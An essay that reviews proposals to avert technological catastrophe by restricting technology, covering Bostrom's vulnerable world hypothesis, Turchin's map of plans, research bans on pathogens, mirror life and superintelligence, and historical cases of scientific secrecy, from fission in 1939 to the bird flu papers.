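# Avoiding Technological Catastrophe by Holding Technology Back: The Proposals and the Case Against Each

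## The danger from new technology, and why some would hold technology back

Holding a technology back means keeping a dangerous capability from existing or spreading, rather than governing how people use it. Over the past century people have proposed this for nuclear physics, engineered pathogens, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, and a few have proposed it for industrial civilization as a whole. The proposals differ a great deal, but most of their proponents fear the same sort of disaster.

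An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition includes some outcomes that many people would survive. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on these risks, gave two examples in an interview with Andy Fitch: a collapse that ruins the environment so badly that people remain foragers forever, and a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and can never be removed.

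In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom also counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. In this scenario humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that anyone could feasibly achieve. This is awkward for anyone who wants to hold technology back, because a thorough enough success would itself be a catastrophe by his definition. Readers who see nothing wrong with a long, modest future at today's level of technology will not want to count stagnation as a catastrophe.

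### Natural and human-made risk

*Homo sapiens* has survived for about 200,000 years, which limits how high the risk of extinction from natural causes is likely to be. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) calculated this limit in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. If asteroids, supervolcanoes and every other natural cause, known or unknown, together had a 1 in 14,000 chance of ending the species in any given year, the chance of surviving this long would be about one in a million. The true annual risk is therefore almost certainly lower. If one also rules out rates that would have made survival less likely than about one in ten, the limit drops to 1 in 87,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 870 a century.

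Nobody would be around to do the calculation if humanity had died out early, so this method might rely on a lucky record. The three researchers tested several models of how a species becomes able to study its own past. If that ability arises through a single chance step, the ceiling changes by less than a factor of two. It fails only if the ability takes a long and nearly fixed time to develop, which they find implausible.

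Inventions come with no such record. Bostrom dates the first human-made existential risk to the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, because some of the physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated, correctly, that it would not. In 1954 American scientists calculated that the new thermonuclear bomb in the Castle Bravo test would yield 6 megatons, and 8 at most. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, thinks it lucky that the mistake was in the second calculation and not the first. People ordinarily learn about risk by getting things wrong and trying again, but as Ord told Fitch, they could not try again after an existential catastrophe.

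Bostrom reports that people who have studied the matter typically put the total existential risk this century at 10 to 20 per cent, around a hundred times the ceiling on natural risk. He admits that this estimate is subjective, whereas the ceiling is calculated from the fossil record. But even if the estimate is ten times too high, technology would still account for most of the danger. Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, names climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI as four of the biggest risks, and only pandemics can arise without technology.

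### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been gray, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck. People cannot put a ball back in the urn, because they have no way to un-invent a technology.

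Nuclear weapons were a gray ball, because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard and expensive to produce. Nobody knew that beforehand. Bostrom imagines a world with different physics, in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's exact version, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make civilization's devastation "extremely likely", unless the world has moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, which today would be more than a billion people, or a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts over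 a decade. Bostrom set this bar lower than existential catastrophe because he wanted to know when the danger would justify drastic remedies, such as mass surveillance or world government, and a disaster well short of extinction might justify them. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The semi-anarchic default condition is Bostrom's name for a world order like the present one. It has three features:

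1. States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from committing a crime, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
2. The world has a limited capacity for global governance. No dependable mechanism gets countries to cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
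3. Motives vary widely. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls those few the apocalyptic residual. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it and is beyond deterrence. In a world of eight billion, that is over 8,000 people, each of whom could destroy a city if nuclear weapons could be made with glass and batteries. Some groups do have the motive, since Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

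Cheap destruction is only one way for a ball to be black. Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability, and labels two of them 2a and 2b because both work through ordinary incentives:

- Type 1 ("easy nukes"): a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will very probably devastate civilization with it.
- Type 2a ("safe first strike"): powerful actors, usually states, are able to devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so, as they would if whoever struck first in a nuclear war came through nearly unharmed.
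- Type 2b ("worse global warming"): a great many people each have an incentive to do some slightly damaging thing, and the damage adds up to devastation.
- Type 0 ("surprising strangelets"): a technology carries a hidden danger, so that people who reasonably expected it to do more good than harm wreck civilization by accident.

Holding technology back requires something different for each type of danger. For type 1, it means stopping nearly everybody, since one determined group may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Type 2a may involve only two governments, but both have strong reasons to go ahead. In type 2b, ordinary people are tempted to go ahead too. In type 0, even a perfectly coordinated world would go ahead, because nobody would know the technology was dangerous.

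Milan Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that the urn is too crude a model of how invention works. Technologies depend on one another in ways that people can chart, he says, so researchers should look into the urn, find the black balls and leave them there. Bostrom had already gone part of the way by suggesting that the balls might differ in texture, with the texture a clue to the colour. Any proposal to hold back one dangerous technology depends on how good such clues are, because it assumes that somebody can recognize the danger in advance. If nobody can, the only way to avoid a black ball is to stop drawing altogether.

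Ćirković also denies that the apocalyptic residual is a fixed group. He thinks totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalize a significant part of it, so heavy surveillance could add to the people it was supposed to catch. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, so we can't estimate the size of the effect from it.

### Risk that builds up and risk taken once

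A hazard rate is the chance of existential catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. Similarly, an old boiler's hazard rate is the chance that it fails this winter, given that it has survived every previous winter. The rate can rise as the boiler ages or fall after a repair.

State risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition. A family in a house with bad wiring lives with this kind of risk, and two years there are about twice as dangerous as one. Transition risk comes only once, from developing or introducing a particular technology, much like the risk of surgery. Putting an operation off for a month does not in itself make it safer, though spending that month finding a better surgeon might.

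The distinction appears to come from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, according to *State vs. step risk*, a short EA Forum reference entry that also calls transition risk "step risk". Its example of a state risk is an asteroid strike, which is more likely by 2030 than by 2029 because there is another year in which it could happen. Its clearest example of a transition risk is AI. The entry argues that natural risks are mostly state risks and human-made ones mostly transition risks, so most of the danger must lie in transitions. That inference is too hasty, because human-made risks can also last. The feared ignition of the atmosphere in 1945 was a transition risk that was over in a moment, but the nuclear arsenals that followed have been a state risk ever since.

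### Restricting a technology and governing it

Suppose a virologist wants to alter a virus to learn which changes would let it spread more easily between people. A government can govern such work by requiring a licence, having a panel weigh the risks against the benefits, and inspecting the laboratory. If the panel approves, the altered virus will exist, under guard, and so will the knowledge of how to make it. A government can instead restrict the work by preventing anyone from doing the experiment. Then there is no altered virus to guard and no result to publish, but also no result to help in designing a vaccine.

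In the summer of 2026 the White House issued a policy with some of each. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), the government will no longer fund seven kinds of experiment. These include work that could make a pathogen more transmissible or help it evade the immune system, and the re-creation of extinct pathogens such as the 1918 influenza virus. An independent board reviews any project that might fall under the ban.

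The barred list also includes mirror life, microbes that scientists would build from molecules of the opposite handedness to those in natural organisms. In theory, these microbes could threaten all life on Earth. The case for restricting them is unusually straightforward because they do not exist yet. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that they could be developed in ten to thirty years.

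In practice, restricting a technology and governing it can be hard to tell apart. The American policy withholds federal money from the experiments but does not outlaw them, and controlling privately funded work would require a new law from Congress. A review can also become a ban if it never ends. Some 40 projects that officials suspended in 2025 remain suspended, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear that the policy's vague wording will leave it unclear which studies the government will support, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

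There is also no clear line between research on mirror life and useful chemistry. Ireland (2026) explains in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that single mirror-image molecules could lead to more effective medicines, and that the idea of a mirror organism grew out of research on such molecules. A ban on the organism therefore requires governance, because somebody must decide how far chemists may go towards making one.

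### Three questions for any proposal

People have disagreed for decades about whether to hold technology back. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann argued that there is no cure for progress, whereas in 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy called for giving up whole lines of research. Bostrom treats restriction as one of four possible responses to a vulnerable world. Anyone who proposes restriction has to answer three questions.

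Delay may not lower the total risk. Holding a technology back postpones its transition risk and may avoid it altogether. But the world still bears its existing state risks in the meantime, and delay may prolong any that the technology would have removed. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that concern for long-term survival should typically favour speeding technology up.

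It is unclear whether anyone could make every laboratory comply with limits on technology. A funding rule in one country binds only the laboratories that want that country's money. A catastrophic technology could still come from other laboratories there or abroad, and those who hold back may only be giving the lead to those who do not.

A narrow restriction on technology may deprive the world of a few medicines, or of some knowledge of how pathogens behave. Martonicz (2026), in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*, reports a warning from infectious disease experts that limits on carefully regulated research could leave countries less prepared for the next outbreak. Broader restrictions would mean greater losses, and a permanent halt to all invention would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

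## Four kinds of proposal, sorted by what each takes away

Any proposal to hold technology back would take something out of the world or keep it from arriving. Asking what that something is gives four kinds of proposal:

- Concealment keeps dangerous knowledge, or discussion of a danger, from spreading. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, tried it when he asked colleagues not to publish on the subject.
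- Abstention, also called relinquishment, is a decision not to develop a technology that people could develop. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, reports that some of the scientists who expect mirror bacteria to become possible want a ban on the research, or at least heavy restrictions.
- Regression means deliberately giving up technology already in use and returning to a simpler level. Theodore Kaczynski, an American who killed three people with homemade bombs, called in a 1995 manifesto for an end to industrial society.
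- Depopulation means reducing the number of people as a way of reducing risk, for example through extreme limits on births.

This classification combines two lists, one by Alexey Turchin, a Russian writer on existential risk, and one by Bostrom. It is not standard, and neither list divides the proposals in quite this way.

Turchin (2018), in *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks*, describes prevention as keeping dangerous technologies out of dangerous hands. Governance tries to do this without removing either the technologies or the people who might misuse them. Concealment, abstention and regression reduce the number of technologies those people can get, and depopulation reduces the number of people.

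A proposal may take away something different from what its proponents want to prevent. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) lists ways to make sure that nobody builds advanced AI. One is to cut off something scarce that AI developers need, such as knowledge of how to build AI, chip factories or electricity. Withholding the knowledge would be concealment. Closing the world's chip factories (about 200, by the paper's count) or switching off the electricity would be regression. Each measure aims at abstention from a single technology, but people who lost their electricity would give up much more.

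It also matters whether a discovery has already happened. The new American policy ends federal funding for re-creating extinct pathogens, but according to 虎嗅网, a team under a scientist at the National Institutes of Health did work of this kind in 2012. The government can abstain from funding more of it, but that doesn't affect what the team already learned. Only concealment could have kept that knowledge from spreading.

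### Turchin's map of plans

In 2014, Turchin began a chart meant to hold every known plan for preventing human extinction, which he describes in *All Possible Ways to Prevent Human Extinction Risks* (2017). In 2015 he asked readers of the web forum LessWrong for additions in a post called *roadmap plan of action to prevent human extinction risks*, offering $50 for each new idea he accepted, up to $500. One reader suggested buying up the world's nuclear material so that nobody could use it. Turchin evaluated about 100 ideas in all, and the crowdsourcing added 21 to the chart. Most of the public's suggestions went under decentralized monitoring, in which citizens and colleagues watch one another for signs of danger.

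He divides the plans into five groups. Plan A is to prevent a catastrophe, and Plan B is to survive one in bunkers, submarines or space colonies. Plan C is to leave records for whatever civilization comes next. Plan D consists of improbable ideas, such as asking aliens for help. He calls the fifth group bad plans.

Turchin also guesses at the plans' chances of success, assuming that a catastrophe is certain unless somebody acts and that only one plan goes ahead. He gives some version of Plan A a 10 per cent chance, Plan B 1 per cent, and Plan C less than 0.01 per cent. He gives no number for the bad plans but says they would make a catastrophe more likely.

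A table in the 2018 article lists four bad ideas: depopulation, "controllable regression", "hope or ignore", and stopping research on existential risk. Stopping this research is a form of concealment, but it conceals a danger rather than the means of causing one. The reason given on the map is that such research only increases the risk. "Hope or ignore" takes nothing away, so it doesn't hold technology back.

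Turchin puts international technology bans and the freezing of dangerous projects under Plan A on the map, not among the bad plans. Plan A also includes "piles of bureaucracy," control over knowledge of mass destruction, and secrecy as a way to slow a catastrophe down. He therefore accepts some abstention and some concealment, but rejects regression and depopulation altogether.

The line between good and bad proposals is not always clear. Turchin lists Kaczynski's Luddism under controlled regression and describes it as the "relinquishment of dangerous science". That sounds much like freezing dangerous projects, which he recommends. Presumably the difference is scale, since freezing a project leaves the rest of science alone, but he does not explain it.

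Turchin mostly asserts his verdict on the bad plans rather than arguing for it. In the article he defines them as plans that would cause a catastrophe rather than prevent one, and gives depopulation, Luddism and deliberate small catastrophes as examples without showing that they fit the definition. In *plan of action to prevent human extinction risks*, a forum post that explains the map, he says that he left many points as self-evident because a full description of each would take a whole book. The map has only a few words on each plan, and some of them are in the plan's favour. For example, he notes that depopulation could preserve resources and make control simpler.

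One can reconstruct some of the missing argument from the rest of the 2018 article. Turchin thinks current measures such as bans can help for a while, but that only future technologies could end most of the risks. His examples are a shield against harmful nanorobots and an "AI Nanny", a limited AI that would watch for threats. A society that had gone back to simpler technology could build neither. He also counts a larger population as a source of resilience, so depopulation would weaken Plan B.

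The argument from future technology depends on Turchin's outlook. He writes as a transhumanist, someone who hopes to overcome human limits such as ageing through technology, and he assumes in the map that technology will go on developing exponentially, with strong AI by about 2050. Kaczynski's sympathizers would reply that the shield and the AI Nanny are the sort of thing they fear. Turchin partly agrees, because he lists both among the plans that could themselves go wrong.

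### Bostrom's four responses

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis predicts devastation only if technological development continues and the world stays in the semi-anarchic default condition. Bostrom therefore looks for a way to change one or the other, and finds four:

1. Restrict technological development.
2. Ensure that there is no large population of actors with the wide range of motives that humans now have.
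3. Establish extremely effective preventive policing.
4. Establish effective global governance.

Only restricting technological development counts as restriction in the sense used here. Policing and global governance leave the technology in the world and control what people and states do with it, although a worldwide ban would probably need both to work. The response about motives is harder to classify. Read literally, it would permit depopulation, since a small enough population would no longer have the full range of motives. Bostrom does not propose this, and instead discusses changing what people want while their number stays roughly constant.

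He thinks a general halt to technology is "exceedingly unpromising". He counts scientific ideas and ways of organizing people as technology, so a complete halt would end nearly all inventive activity everywhere. He is more open to limited abstention. For example, he would discourage research into laser isotope separation because it might let people enrich uranium for bombs in a smaller plant or with less energy, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for that risk.

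Bostrom would welcome some technological regression. He says the world would probably be safer if uranium became harder to enrich. He doubts that anyone can bring this about, so he proposes differential technological development instead, which means slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones.

Bostrom discusses concealment separately from his list of four, among more specific countermeasures such as deterring criminals and limiting access to materials. He considers censorship "at best a stopgap measure". Turchin seems more hopeful about secrecy, since he puts it among the good plans without a warning.

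### Differences within a kind

Two proposals of the same kind can differ so much that an objection to one does not apply to the other. Five further questions help distinguish them.

Proposals differ most obviously in how much technology they cover. The American pathogen policy covers only a few kinds of experiment in one field. At the other extreme, Turchin's map includes an "ecological civilization without technology". A wider proposal gives up more and requires more people to obey it, but it depends less on anyone's ability to identify the dangerous inventions in advance.

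Proposals also differ in how long their restrictions would last. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in its *Summary* (2026), distinguishes a short pause in AI development from a long moratorium. The pause would give governments time to prepare the moratorium, during which people could still use narrow AI on medical problems, for instance. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in MIRI's draft agreement *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt with no fixed end date. It would last until AI development can go ahead without catastrophic risk, which they think might take decades. Such a halt is temporary only if people can meet that condition and agree that they have met it.

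Some proposals rely on consent and others on force. Szilard had no power over other physicists and could only try to persuade them. A condition on funding falls in between. An American laboratory that takes federal money and breaks the new rules on pathogens can lose that money and be barred from new federal life-science grants for five years. The policy's drafters evidently want to go further. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, quotes their view that some research "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance".

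How long a measure is meant to last doesn't determine whether people can undo it. A parliament can repeal a ban it meant to be permanent, but people who destroy a technology, expecting to lose it only briefly, may never get it back. Turchin and colleagues consider the extreme case of somebody stopping AI by setting off nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere. The electromagnetic pulses would destroy all unshielded electronics, and mass starvation could follow. If civilization recovered, people could build AI again, so the attack would give only temporary protection despite the irreversible loss of life. The researchers call such destructive measures impractical and morally unacceptable.

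Finally, a proposal that specifies only what "we" should give up is hard to judge, because its risks depend so much on who would enforce it. Turchin admits that his own recommended plan "has no agent", because it describes what humanity as a whole could do, and humanity is not united. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, name the United States and China, which would lead a coalition of other countries.

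### Five proposals sorted

| Proposal | What it takes away | Kind | Scope and duration | Who acts, and how | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard's appeal to physicists not to publish on chain reactions | Knowledge | Concealment | One line of physics, with no fixed end | Scientists, voluntarily | Yes, by publishing |
| Kaczynski's call to end industrial society | Technology in use | Regression | Nearly all modern technology, permanently | Revolutionaries, by force | Only by rebuilding industry |
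| Extreme birth control, from Turchin's map | People | Depopulation | No particular technology, with no stated end | Presumably governments, by compulsion | Slowly, over generations |
| The halt to superintelligence proposed by Scher and colleagues | The next invention, and a practice already in use | Abstention and regression | One technology, until it is safe | A coalition under the United States and China, by treaty and pressure | Yes, by lifting the limits |
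| Screening of DNA orders | Some customers' access to some DNA | Governance | Dangerous sequences, with no fixed end | DNA suppliers, under government rules | Yes, by changing the rules |

The proposed halt to superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at every mental task, is mostly abstention, because nobody has built such an AI. But Scher and colleagues would also prohibit training any new AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit companies had already passed by 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times that many for its R1 model. This part of the proposal is regression, because developers would have to give up something they already do, although everyone could keep using the existing models.

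The same agreement would restrict research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that these restrictions fill a gap left by controls on computer chips, since AI also improves through better algorithms. A research ban belongs under abstention rather than concealment, because it is meant to stop researchers from finding something out, not to stop them from telling others what they found.

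DNA screening is a form of governance, although it looks like a restriction. Biologists can order DNA from companies that assemble it to a given sequence, and screening means checking those orders for dangerous ones. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organization in Washington, calls the government's new system for federally funded science workable and urges Congress to extend it to everyone else. Screening denies a few customers the DNA they ordered, but the technology stays in use, and someone decides whether to approve each order.

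Bostrom suggests a stricter version, in which DNA synthesis machines would not be freely sold and a small number of closely monitored companies would sell synthesis as a service instead. This is still governance in the sense that the world would keep the technology, though biologists who had to give up their machines might well disagree with the label.

### Scoring a plan

Sorting a proposal does not settle whether anyone should adopt it. For that, Turchin proposes to measure how much a plan changes the total probability of a global catastrophe for each dollar spent. He takes three things into account:

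- the chance that the plan succeeds if somebody carries it out;
- its opportunity cost, meaning the chance that other plans fail because of this one, as space colonization would if people gave up technology;
- the risk that the plan itself creates, such as a world government that turns into a dictatorship.

Suppose that a ban on some technology would prevent a catastrophe in 10 cases out of 100. In 6 other cases, enforcing the ban would lead to a war that destroys civilization. In another 5, the banned technology would have saved the world from something else. The ban would then do slightly more harm than good, because it would lead to catastrophe in 11 cases and prevent it in 10. By this reckoning, a plan is bad if the risk it creates and the benefits it gives up together outweigh its chance of success. Turchin does not do this calculation for depopulation or regression.

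He would have trouble doing it, since he concedes that probability is hard to apply to unprecedented events that can happen only once. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on existential risk, goes further and finds it hard to justify using expected value, the sum of each outcome's worth multiplied by its probability, to make decisions under such uncertainty. But it shares Turchin's worry about plans that backfire. It uses the term "response risk" for the danger that researchers will recommend responses that do humanity more harm than good, and says there are many historical precedents. It is probably safer to use Turchin's criteria as a checklist than to calculate with them.

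Turchin also judges a plan by how long it takes, how much it costs, its moral drawbacks, whether it has other benefits, such as preventing smaller disasters, and how strong the proof is that it is the right plan. Abstention can be quick and inexpensive because a government can ban something with the institutions it already has. Turchin expects low-technology measures like this to start sooner and cost less than advanced ones, though he thinks they are limited in scope.

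Moral cost fits the scheme badly. Turchin treats it, like time and price, as a factor in whether decision-makers will adopt a plan. A plan that killed a billion people would therefore lose points only to the extent that the killing made governments less likely to adopt it. He also measures moral cost by the number of lives lost in carrying out the plan. By that measure, a government could forbid most of its citizens to have children and enforce the rule with prison sentences, and the plan would have no moral cost.

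## Keeping dangerous knowledge secret

There are two proposals for secrecy, and each needs its own defence. One is to hide technical knowledge that could help someone cause a catastrophe, such as how to make a virus more contagious. The other is to hide discussion of catastrophic risk itself, so that fewer people learn that such a virus is possible.

Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary for both in *Information Hazards* (2011). An information hazard is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that is dangerous even without the details, such as using nuclear fission to power a bomb. An attention hazard comes from pointing to something already public. For example, a warning can show a would-be attacker which facts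 matter among the thousands they might otherwise have to search through.

The argument for hiding technical knowledge is that few of the people who would like to kill millions could do the original research, but many more could follow a published method. Scientists can also publish a withheld result later, but they can't make it secret again once it is out.

The best evidence for hiding discussion of risk is a 1999 Al-Qaeda memo that reporters later found on a computer in Kabul. In it, Ayman al-Zawahiri, then the group's second-in-command, wrote that Al-Qaeda had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by worrying repeatedly about how easy they were to make. A warning can also start a race. In 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on one.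 The American government eventually responded by building the bomb.

Turchin's map lists stopping research on existential risk as a bad plan, with notes such as "Do not advertise" the idea, "We can't measure the probability" and "Do nothing". His own Plan A instead includes popularization and courses on existential risk in schools.

He seems right to reject silence as a general policy, because Zawahiri's memo supports it only for dangers that somebody might cause on purpose. Hearing that an accident could happen will not inspire anyone to cause it. Before the 1986 disaster at Chernobyl, Soviet authorities did not tell the operators there what they had learned from a 1975 accident at a reactor of the same type near Leningrad. The Manhattan Project's physicists could rule out an ignition of the atmosphere only because one of them, Edward Teller, had raised the possibility.

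Secrecy about a danger also makes abstention harder, because people can't agree to avoid something that nobody may mention. In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists publicly warned about mirror life in the journal *Science*. They accepted some attention hazard for the chance to persuade other scientists not to build it. That trade seems reasonable for something many years away and very difficult to make, but it would be worse for a weapon that somebody could assemble next week.

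### Easy nukes

Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment also involves a secret. It begins with real events. On 12 September 1933, Szilard read in a newspaper that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". This annoyed Szilard so much that he went for a walk, during which he thought of the chain reaction. Bostrom then supposes that Szilard also discovers the bomb made of glass, metal and a battery.

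Szilard first asks the few physicists most likely to have the same idea not to publish anything that leads towards it. Few of them will agree unless he explains why, but explaining spreads the secret to the people best able to develop it. Meanwhile physics advances, and before long any inventive science student could work out the method.

He then goes to the government with Einstein's help, and Bostrom supposes that Roosevelt manages to ban all nuclear physics outside a few guarded laboratories. The government can't explain the ban without revealing the secret, so it faces fierce political and legal opposition. It closes university physics departments and forces out many of their staff and students. Those people have free time and a strong clue, since they know that something in their old field frightened the president. Some work out what it is. A few of them tell colleagues to show that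 they know, or publish because they think the ban is wrong. Employees of the guarded laboratories accidentally reveal details, and spies carry the secret abroad. Even if none of this happens, foreign physicists discover the method for themselves.

Once the secret is out, the government can only try to control the materials. It confiscates glass and batteries and enforces the ban with constant surveillance, while people with hidden supplies destroy one city after another. In Bostrom's worst case, civilization collapses so far that nobody can assemble a bomb. Even then, the survivors remember how the bomb worked, so the danger returns as soon as they relearn how to make glass and generate electricity.

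Bostrom designed his thought experiment so that secrecy is the only defence and the secret fits in one sentence. Real nuclear weapons require scarce material and a large industry as well as knowledge, which is why only nine states have them although the principle has been public for more than eighty years. The thought experiment shows that secrecy is least reliable when the world would depend on it most, because such a short idea is much harder to contain than a data hazard that runs to thousands of pages of engineering.

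### Fission in 1939 and 1940

Szilard faced a milder version of this problem in real life. In 1936 he assigned a patent on the chain reaction to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In January 1939, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin published their discovery that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. Every nuclear physicist could now see that the next question was whether a splitting nucleus releases enough new neutrons to split others. Szilard could explain his worry freely to his colleagues because they already knew most of the secret, but he still needed their agreement.

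The historian Spencer Weart described what followed in *Scientists with a Secret* (1976). In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was working on the same question, suggesting they might keep quiet about any neutrons they found. In March his group and Enrico Fermi's, both at Columbia University in New York, detected neutrons. Fermi disliked secrecy but went along with it, and the Columbia physicists asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold their papers. Victor Weisskopf, another refugee physicist, cabled colleagues in Europe, and Patrick Blackett replied from Britain that the journal *Nature* and the Royal Society would probably cooperate.

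Joliot-Curie refused. His team had published its discovery of the neutrons in March. He cabled that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already received news of related work in Washington. Weart thinks competition to be first and a belief in open science also played a part. On 22 April the French team published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons for each fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but either would make a chain reaction look possible. By then the Columbia group had given up on secrecy and published too.

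Within days, two pairs of German scientists wrote to their government about uranium. Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth told the war ministry that it might yield an explosive far more powerful than any existing one, and that the first country to use it would have an unsurpassable advantage. It is hard to say how much later they would have written if the Paris team had not published, because fission was a German discovery and others were also measuring the neutrons it released. By January 1940 the Princeton physicist Louis Turner could review about a hundred published papers on fission.

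The second attempt at secrecy went better. In the spring of 1940 Fermi found that graphite absorbs very few neutrons, so it could be used to build a reactor. Szilard asked him not to publish, and Fermi lost his temper, but the head of the Columbia physics department took Szilard's side. In June, however, two physicists in California published their discovery of element 93, a step toward plutonium. After British scientists complained, the physicist Gregory Breit organized a committee to review papers on fission before American journals printed them. This eased Szilard's dilemma, because the committee could hold a paper back without explaining everything to its author. Turner's paper on what was later named plutonium did not appear until 1946.

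The silence about graphite may have mattered a good deal. In early 1941 Walther Bothe measured German graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, probably because his sample was impure. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce and came from a single plant in Norway. A published American figure would have shown Bothe his mistake. Some historians doubt that the silence was decisive, since other German scientists suspected the impurities and the army thought pure graphite would be too expensive.

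In *Restricted Data* (2021), a history of American nuclear secrecy, Alex Wellerstein traces the start of that secrecy to these refugee scientists rather than to the army. The army's later system was far larger and had legal force, but Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project still obtained the secret. Bostrom, citing the historian David Holloway, says that without the spies the Soviet Union would have had its bomb within another year or two. By that estimate, perfect secrecy after 1942 would have delayed the second nuclear power only from 1949 to 1950 or 1951. The bombing of Hiroshima made public the most valuable piece of information, that a bomb was possible at all.

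### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The fission physicists improvised their procedure. By 2011 the United States had a standing body for such questions in biology, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which could advise the government but not censor anyone. That autumn it considered two papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely passed from person to person. In studies funded by the American government, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research.

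In December 2011 the board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The journals were willing to consider this if the government found a way to send the missing details to scientists who needed them. In January, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but it lasted about a year. In February a meeting at the World Health Organization, attended mostly by flu specialists, supported publishing both papers in full after a delay.

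The board met again at the end of March to look at revised versions. It supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Its members had heard more about how dangerous the viruses were and how the results might help public health officials spot a threatening strain in the wild, and had learned that no workable system existed for sharing the details only with selected people. The Dutch government then insisted that Fouchier apply for an export licence before sending his paper to *Science*, which he did under protest. Both papers were in print by the end of June 2012.

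Secrecy lasted about ten months after the teams submitted the papers, and it was never complete. Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before the board gave its advice. Newspaper readers around the world then learned from coverage of the dispute that scientists could make such a virus, though the data were still secret. No known attack has used either paper, but that is weak evidence that publication was safe, since very few people have both the motive and the skill.

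The board also met only after the viruses existed and many people knew about them, so it could only choose between publishing the research in full or in part. A funding agency that reviewed the proposals years earlier could have decided whether anyone should do the experiments at all, and if it had chosen abstention, there would have been nothing to conceal.

### How secrets get out

Suppose that 50 people know a secret and that each has a 2 per cent chance of disclosing it each year, independently of the others. Each person has a 98 per cent chance of keeping the secret for a year, but the chance that all 50 do is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent. The chance that the secret gets out is therefore about 64 per cent within a year and 87 per cent within two. With only ten people, it is 18 per cent in the first year but reaches 64 per cent after five, because ten people have as many opportunities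 to disclose the secret in five years as 50 people have in one.

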